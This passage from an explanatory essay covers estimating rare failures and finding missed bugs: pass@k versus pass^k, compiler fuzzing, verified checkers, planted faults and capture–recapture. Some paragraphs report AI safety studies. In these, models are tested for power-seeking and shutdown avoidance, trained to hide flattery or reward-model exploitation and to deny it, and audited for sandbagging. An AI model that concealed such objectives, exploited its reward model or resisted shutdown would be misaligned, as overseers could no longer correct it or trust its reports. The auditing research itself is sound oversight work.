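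An average that high means the other 28% of the forecasts missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could be a small difference in actual risk. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A low forecast could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of zero failures. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Using only small samples in which the model never favoured the bad option, they forecast how often it would do so in the full set. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.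 That error is too large to certify a failure rate, but the forecasts are good enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear among the next 100,000 queries.

The forecasts have demanding assumptions:

- Queries in service must resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers break this assumption, and so do customers who find new uses for it.
- The trend among the ten worst queries must continue. If one rare kind of query is far more dangerous than the rest and the sample contains none of it, the line will miss it.
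- The trend must hold over a long distance. The experiments covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, but a popular model answers billions.

### Passing once and passing every time

Some benchmarks give a model several attempts at a task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Pass@4* is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, while *pass^4* is the chance that all four are. If a model answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, its pass@4 is over 99.99% but its pass^4 is only 81%.

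Humanity's First Exam tests models on easy tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four versions of one task. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on 18 models and calculated two scores for a random four of the six attempts. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the four is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. If five of the six answers are right, the prompt scores 100% on pass@4 but 33% on pass^4, because only a third of the possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, requires 16 correct answers, four for each version of the task.

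| Model | One attempt | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Two models with similar single-attempt scores can differ much more on family pass^4, a stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about 4 percentage points on single attempts and by almost 19 on family pass^4.

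Giving a model credit for one success can also hide an improvement completely. When only one of 16 attempts across a family had to be correct, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 100% at both low and high reasoning effort, but its family pass^4 rose from 63.1% to 80.5%.

Kelly and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect scores on the looser measure that a lack of ability rarely causes leading models to fail these tasks. This overstates the models' ability, because the measure counts a success on one version as ability on all four. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so nearly all its failures come from about 2% of the prompts, which it gets wrong almost every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much less consistent, with a 31-point gap between the two scores. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and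 half from prompts with mixed results.

Repeating a prompt is a poor substitute for varying it. Six attempts at 544 prompts give 3,264 results, but for a model as consistent as GPT-6.2 Astra, they provide little more information than 544 would. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced only 11. A benchmark without it would have made the task look almost solved.

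Four correct answers to one prompt are also weak evidence that the model answers it reliably. By the zero-failure formula, the model could still get it wrong up to 53% of the time.

These scores probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in everyday use, because the researchers kept a prompt only if it had made at least one model fail. People answered the original versions of the tasks correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody tested them on repeated attempts or on the other versions. Errors by the AI grader could raise or lower the scores. An audit found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable, but the audit didn't cover wrong answers that the grader had marked right.

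Which measure to use depends on what happens after a wrong answer. An AI system that writes Lean proofs can be useful even if many of its attempts fail, because the kernel should reject those attempts, so pass@4 is a reasonable measure. Pass^4 is much more relevant for an agent that pays invoices without anyone checking.

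## Finding failures that the existing checks miss

A run without failures can limit how often a system fails, and a Good–Turing estimate suggests how much of its use the tests have missed. Neither one finds the missing failures. The methods below search for them or estimate how many remain. Each has a blind spot of its own, so the choice depends partly on what a team already has:

| Method | Needs | Finds | Still misses |
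|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs against a property | A rule that every correct output satisfies | Outputs that break the rule | Wrong outputs that satisfy the rule, and rare triggers |
| Metamorphic testing | A relation between the outputs for related inputs | Inconsistent outputs | Consistent errors |
| Differential testing | Two or more implementations | Disagreements | Errors that all the implementations share |
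| Generated invalid cases | A way to build cases that are certain to be invalid | False acceptances | Kinds of invalid case that the generator can't build |
| Leaving out one family | Several families of controls | Poor performance on unfamiliar cases | Families unlike any in the set |
| Planted faults | A separate team to plant them | The share of planted faults that the checks catch | Natural faults unlike the planted ones |
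| Capture–recapture | At least two separate searches | An estimate of how many faults remain | Faults that no search could find |
| Escaped-failure review | A record of failures in use | The gap that let each failure through | Failures that haven't happened or that nobody noticed |

### Random inputs against a stated property

In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes down a rule that every correct output must satisfy, and a tool tries random inputs until an output breaks it. The programmer doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input, so the tool can try thousands.

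This method easily catches the faulty median function from earlier, which sometimes returns y when it should return x. At least two of the three inputs must be no larger than the median, and at least two must be no smaller. Given 2, 1, 3, the function returns 1, which breaks the rule because only one input is no larger than 1. This happens whenever y is the smallest number and z the largest, which is one of the six possible orders of three different numbers. Testing twenty random triples therefore exposes the fault about 97% of the time, even if the programmer never suspected that order mattered.

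A weaker property, such as requiring the output to be one of the three inputs, would have missed the bug because this function's wrong answers also meet that requirement. Random inputs are also unlikely to trigger rare failures. If a program fails on only one of a billion possible inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

### Relations between outputs

*Metamorphic testing* compares a program's outputs for related inputs. It is useful when the right output is hard to determine. For example, a tester may not know the shortest route between two cities, but it can't be longer than the shortest route through a third city.

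The median of three numbers shouldn't depend on their order. The faulty function returns 2 for 1, 2, 3 but 1 for 2, 1, 3, so a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the median. Adding 10 to every input should also add 10 to the median. The faulty function satisfies this relation because it makes the same mistake both times, returning 1 for 2, 1, 3 and 11 for 12, 11, 13. Testers therefore need several relations that would fail for different reasons.

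### Comparing independent implementations

*Differential testing* gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job. If they disagree, at least one is wrong.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) used this method on compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Their tool, Csmith, writes a random C program. Several compilers translate the program, and a script runs each translation and compares the results. With three or more compilers, one whose result differs from the majority's is probably wrong.

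The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as a signed integer growing too large for the memory that holds it. Two correct compilers may treat a program with undefined behaviour differently, which would look like a bug. Csmith avoids these behaviours by analysing each program while generating it and adding safety checks.

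In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of the popular compiler GCC translated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 bugs reported to them their highest priority, so at least some of the bugs mattered beyond randomly generated programs.

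The compilers' own test suites had missed the bugs Csmith found, and a line coverage report would hardly have helped reveal them. Adding 10,000 Csmith-generated programs to GCC's suite raised its line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58%. Yang and colleagues attribute much of Csmith's success to unusual combinations of language features, which line coverage doesn't measure.

### What Csmith found in a verified compiler

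CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. In one, the program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled code returned false. All six bugs were in code the proof didn't cover, in the part of the compiler that first reads the program. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to include some of that code.

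Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of a processor. The description left out a limit on the size of one number in an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions in which that number was too large. The assembler rejected these instructions, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

In the other compilers, Csmith had found many bugs in the middle stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster. It found none in CompCert's middle stages, and by early 2011 it could no longer find any case where CompCert's development version produced wrong code, despite about six years of processor time. This is good evidence for the proof, because Csmith had found bugs in every other compiler.

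Finding no bugs with Csmith is weaker evidence about features that Csmith doesn't generate. In 2011 these included strings, recursion and floating-point numbers. Frama-C's *We have a Csmith-proof framework* (2011) describes C analysis tools in which Csmith could find no more bugs. During the same period, Frama-C's developers were fixing bugs in those tools that Csmith had not found.

### Fuzzing a verified checker and an unverified one

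Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system if an automatic analysis finds them safe. The analysis rejects some safe programs, so an extension called BCF lets users attach a proof of safety, called a certificate. BCF's checker checks whether the certificate is valid, and if it accepts an invalid one, a dangerous program could be loaded.

In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) built a replacement for BCF's checker, also called Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. While doing so, they found 13 bugs in BCF's checker. BCF's checker accepted two kinds of proof step without checking them, and these made up 7.2% of the steps in one set of real programs.

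Ordinary use had not revealed this. Of 1,588 real program files, Linux loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362 with either checker. The certificates for those files came from a tool designed to write valid proofs, so they were mostly positive controls.

To get invalid certificates, the researchers randomly changed single bytes or swapped whole steps in real ones, then ran about 64 million of the results through both checkers. Because of Keel's proof, if BCF accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF was wrong or the step was valid but outside the rules that Keel supports. A person could read the step and decide which.

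| How the researchers first found the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| An attempt to prove a rule correct failed | 2 |
| A comparison of BCF's code with Keel's specification | 6 |
| Both that comparison and fuzzing | 3 |
| Fuzzing alone | 2 |

Fuzzing also found the two bugs in the top row again, for a total of seven. One of the bugs that only fuzzing found let BCF's checker swap the halves of a number. In binary, 00000001 followed by 00000000 is 256, and swapping the halves gives 1, but the checker accepted a proof that the two numbers are equal.

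One of the six bugs that fuzzing missed requires a formula nested more than 64 levels deep, which random changes are unlikely to produce. It was found by reading the code. Keel itself never crashed, hung or leaked memory on any of the 64 million certificates. Its proof already implied this, but the fuzzing also tested the proof's assumptions, such as the correctness of the compiler.

### Generating cases that must fail

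A generator that produces only valid cases can't find false acceptances, however long it runs. In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in software for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it.

The software turns a program into a list of equations. Running the program produces a record of its input, intermediate values and output, and the software should accept the record only if it satisfies every equation. If one equation is missing, every correct record still satisfies the rest, so honest runs all pass. But a dishonest user may be able to get a false record accepted, for example to withdraw money without permission.

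An earlier tool, Circuzz, generated only valid runs and applied metamorphic relations to them. Watzinger and colleagues extended its program generator and added a way to make false records. Their tool runs a program on two inputs that give different outputs, then combines the input of one run with the output of the other. In one test, the program returned 42 for input 1 and 123 for input 0, so a record pairing input 1 with output 123 had to be false.

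Random intermediate values would probably break several equations at once, so the software would reject the record even if the equation that mattered was missing. The tool therefore mixes the intermediate values from the two honest runs in several ways, to make the false record look as much like a real one as possible. A computer can produce these hard negatives in large numbers.

The tool found 13 bugs in four products, and seven of them could let false results through. One of the seven earned a $70,000 reward. The researchers then gave both methods ten attempts of up to a week each to find known bugs again:

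| Bug | Attempts that found it with false records | Attempts that found it with valid runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Missing equations in gnark's curve arithmetic | 10 | 0 |
| Lost equations when Noir translates large constraints | 10 | 0 |
| A flag in Noir that no equation links to its data | 9 | 0 |
| Missing equations after a return statement in Corset | 1 | 0 |
| Wrongly deleted number conversions in Noir | 2 | 10 |

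Valid runs found none of the four missing-equation bugs in 40 attempts. They did much better on the last bug, which also disrupts honest runs.

The bugs a generator finds depend on the range of programs it produces as well as the kind of record. When the researchers stopped their generator from using arrays, local definitions and library functions, it no longer found the gnark bug or the flag bug, because both are in library code. It found Noir's lost-equations bug faster, in a median of 16 minutes instead of 81, probably because simpler programs trigger that bug more often. Neither method rediscovered a crash that requires the exact number 2^128 in a particular kind of expression.

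### Leaving out one family

Someone has to decide what a generator produces. To estimate how a check will do on a kind of case that nobody has thought of, its developers can build it without one family of controls, test it on that family, and repeat this for each family.

Suppose a spam filter's negative controls are personal letters, receipts, newsletters and appointment reminders. The filter wrongly flags 2% of new examples when trained on all four, but it flags 30% of receipts when they are left out of training. The 30% is a better guide to how it will handle the next unfamiliar kind of message, because the 2% only measures errors on familiar kinds. The planet detector was accidentally tested this way. It had never trained on real false positives and did no better than chance on them.

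In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and tested whether an AI agent with various tools could discover them. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The first method showed a model examples of not confessing, and the second also penalised confessions. The researchers developed their tools only on models trained by the first method.

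Some of the tools read a model's internal activity. Among models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had been through the first kind of training, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points if it had been through the second. A benchmark without the second kind would have made the tools look generally useful.

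Leaving out a family works well for a check that learns from examples, because its builders can retrain it from scratch without that family. It works less well for handwritten rules, because a programmer can't forget a family they have already seen. Someone else has to withhold it from them from the start. The result may still be too optimistic, because the same people thought up all the known families.

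### Faults planted by a separate team

Mutation testing plants faults automatically. A separate team can plant and hide subtler faults, which the people who run the checks then have to find without knowing what they are.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one such exercise, an *auditing game* that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a program that scores a model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then studied the language model's behaviour, internal activity and training data.

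Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Outside auditors will often lack that access too. The game shows that such an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to reliably estimate how often it would.

The game also had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included harmless models as decoys, and its auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones.

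People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat each audit 16 times. They warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, because the planting leaves traces.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate roughly how many natural faults there are. If a team's checks catch 30 natural faults and 15 of 20 planted ones, they may be catching three-quarters of the natural faults too, which would mean there are 40 natural faults in all. As with mutants, this assumes that the natural faults are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

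### Estimating how many faults remain

*Capture–recapture* gives a similar estimate without planting anything. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many in a second catch have marks. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, people began applying it to software inspections in 1992.

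Suppose two teams search the same program separately. Team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 15, and 6 faults are on both lists.

1. Team A found 6 of team B's 15 faults, or 40%.
2. If B's faults are typical, A found about 40% of all the faults.
3. The total is therefore about 20 / 0.4 = 50.
4. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different faults, so about 21 remain.

In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, so a small overlap makes the estimate imprecise. Chance could easily have produced 4 or 8 shared faults, and the estimate would then have been 75 or about 38, respectively.

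The estimate also assumes that the searches are independent. Suppose the program has 80 faults, but neither team can find 30 of them because both work from a specification that omits a requirement. The teams could still find 20 and 15 of the other 50 faults, with 6 in common. They would again estimate that 21 faults remain, but the true number would be 51.

Two searches that look for different things may overlap too little, which can make the estimate of hidden bugs too high. In the BCF checker, reading the code found nine bugs and fuzzing found seven, with three in common, which suggests 21 bugs in total, 8 of them still hidden. But the researchers already knew about two of the fuzzer's bugs from failed proofs. If reading the code would have found those two as well, it would have found 11 bugs, 5 of them shared with fuzzing, and the estimated total would fall to about 15, with 2 still hidden.

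Estimates from a few people tend to be too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. If two teams estimate that 21 faults remain, they have good reason to keep looking. Even if they estimate that none remain, they may have missed some, so the estimate is a poor reason to stop.

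### Independent programmers make some of the same mistakes

The best-known evidence of shared blind spots comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The idea is that different programmers will make different mistakes, so the majority answer will usually be right.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that independently written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions. Each version ran on a million tests, as Ganssle recounts in a column on software safety. The versions were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.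 Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption didn't hold for their program.

Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one input in a million. If half of each version's failures come from the same difficult inputs, both fail on about one input in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Teams that look for faults have the same problem, because a case that is hard for one programmer to get right may also be hard for another to think of testing.

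Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. Their result covers a single program, and overlap probably varies a lot. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. However, comparing the compilers' results would not have revealed an error that every compiler made.

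Even when programs have different bugs, an attacker can combine the bugs, as in the file that passed two Lean checkers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to produce and people are experimenting with them again. Versions from one model may well share more mistakes than versions from 27 people, so anyone who relies on a vote should first measure how often the versions fail together.

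### Reviewing the failures that escaped

Some failures will get past all these methods and reach users. In an *escaped-failure review*, the team asks of each one which check should have caught it, then adds the whole family of similar cases to the test set:

1. Turn the failure into a test, and confirm that the test fails on the version that was in use.
2. Find the check that should have caught it, and work out which of the four conditions for exposing a fault was missing, to decide whether the suite needs new inputs or a better oracle.
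3. Describe the family more broadly than the incident, and write or generate several members.
4. Run the new tests on the repaired version and on similar parts of the system.
5. Keep some members of the family from the programmers who make the repair, because a repair may work only for the examples they have seen.

The tests for the misplaced aircraft, for example, needed an oracle that checked position. A test for that one aircraft at that one point would catch only an exact repeat of the failure. The family is every manoeuvre whose tests check the order of the steps but not where the aircraft flies them.

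BCF's checker shows why the broader search is worth the effort. One of its rules simplified comparisons between products without requiring that the products fit in the available bits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 is −128, so the rule could prove a false statement. The rule for unsigned numbers had the same gap, which would have remained if a programmer had fixed and tested only the first rule.

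A review can cover only the failures that somebody reports. Users report crashes, but they may not notice wrong answers that look reasonable. Teams can find some of these by regularly checking a random sample of outputs that nobody complained about.
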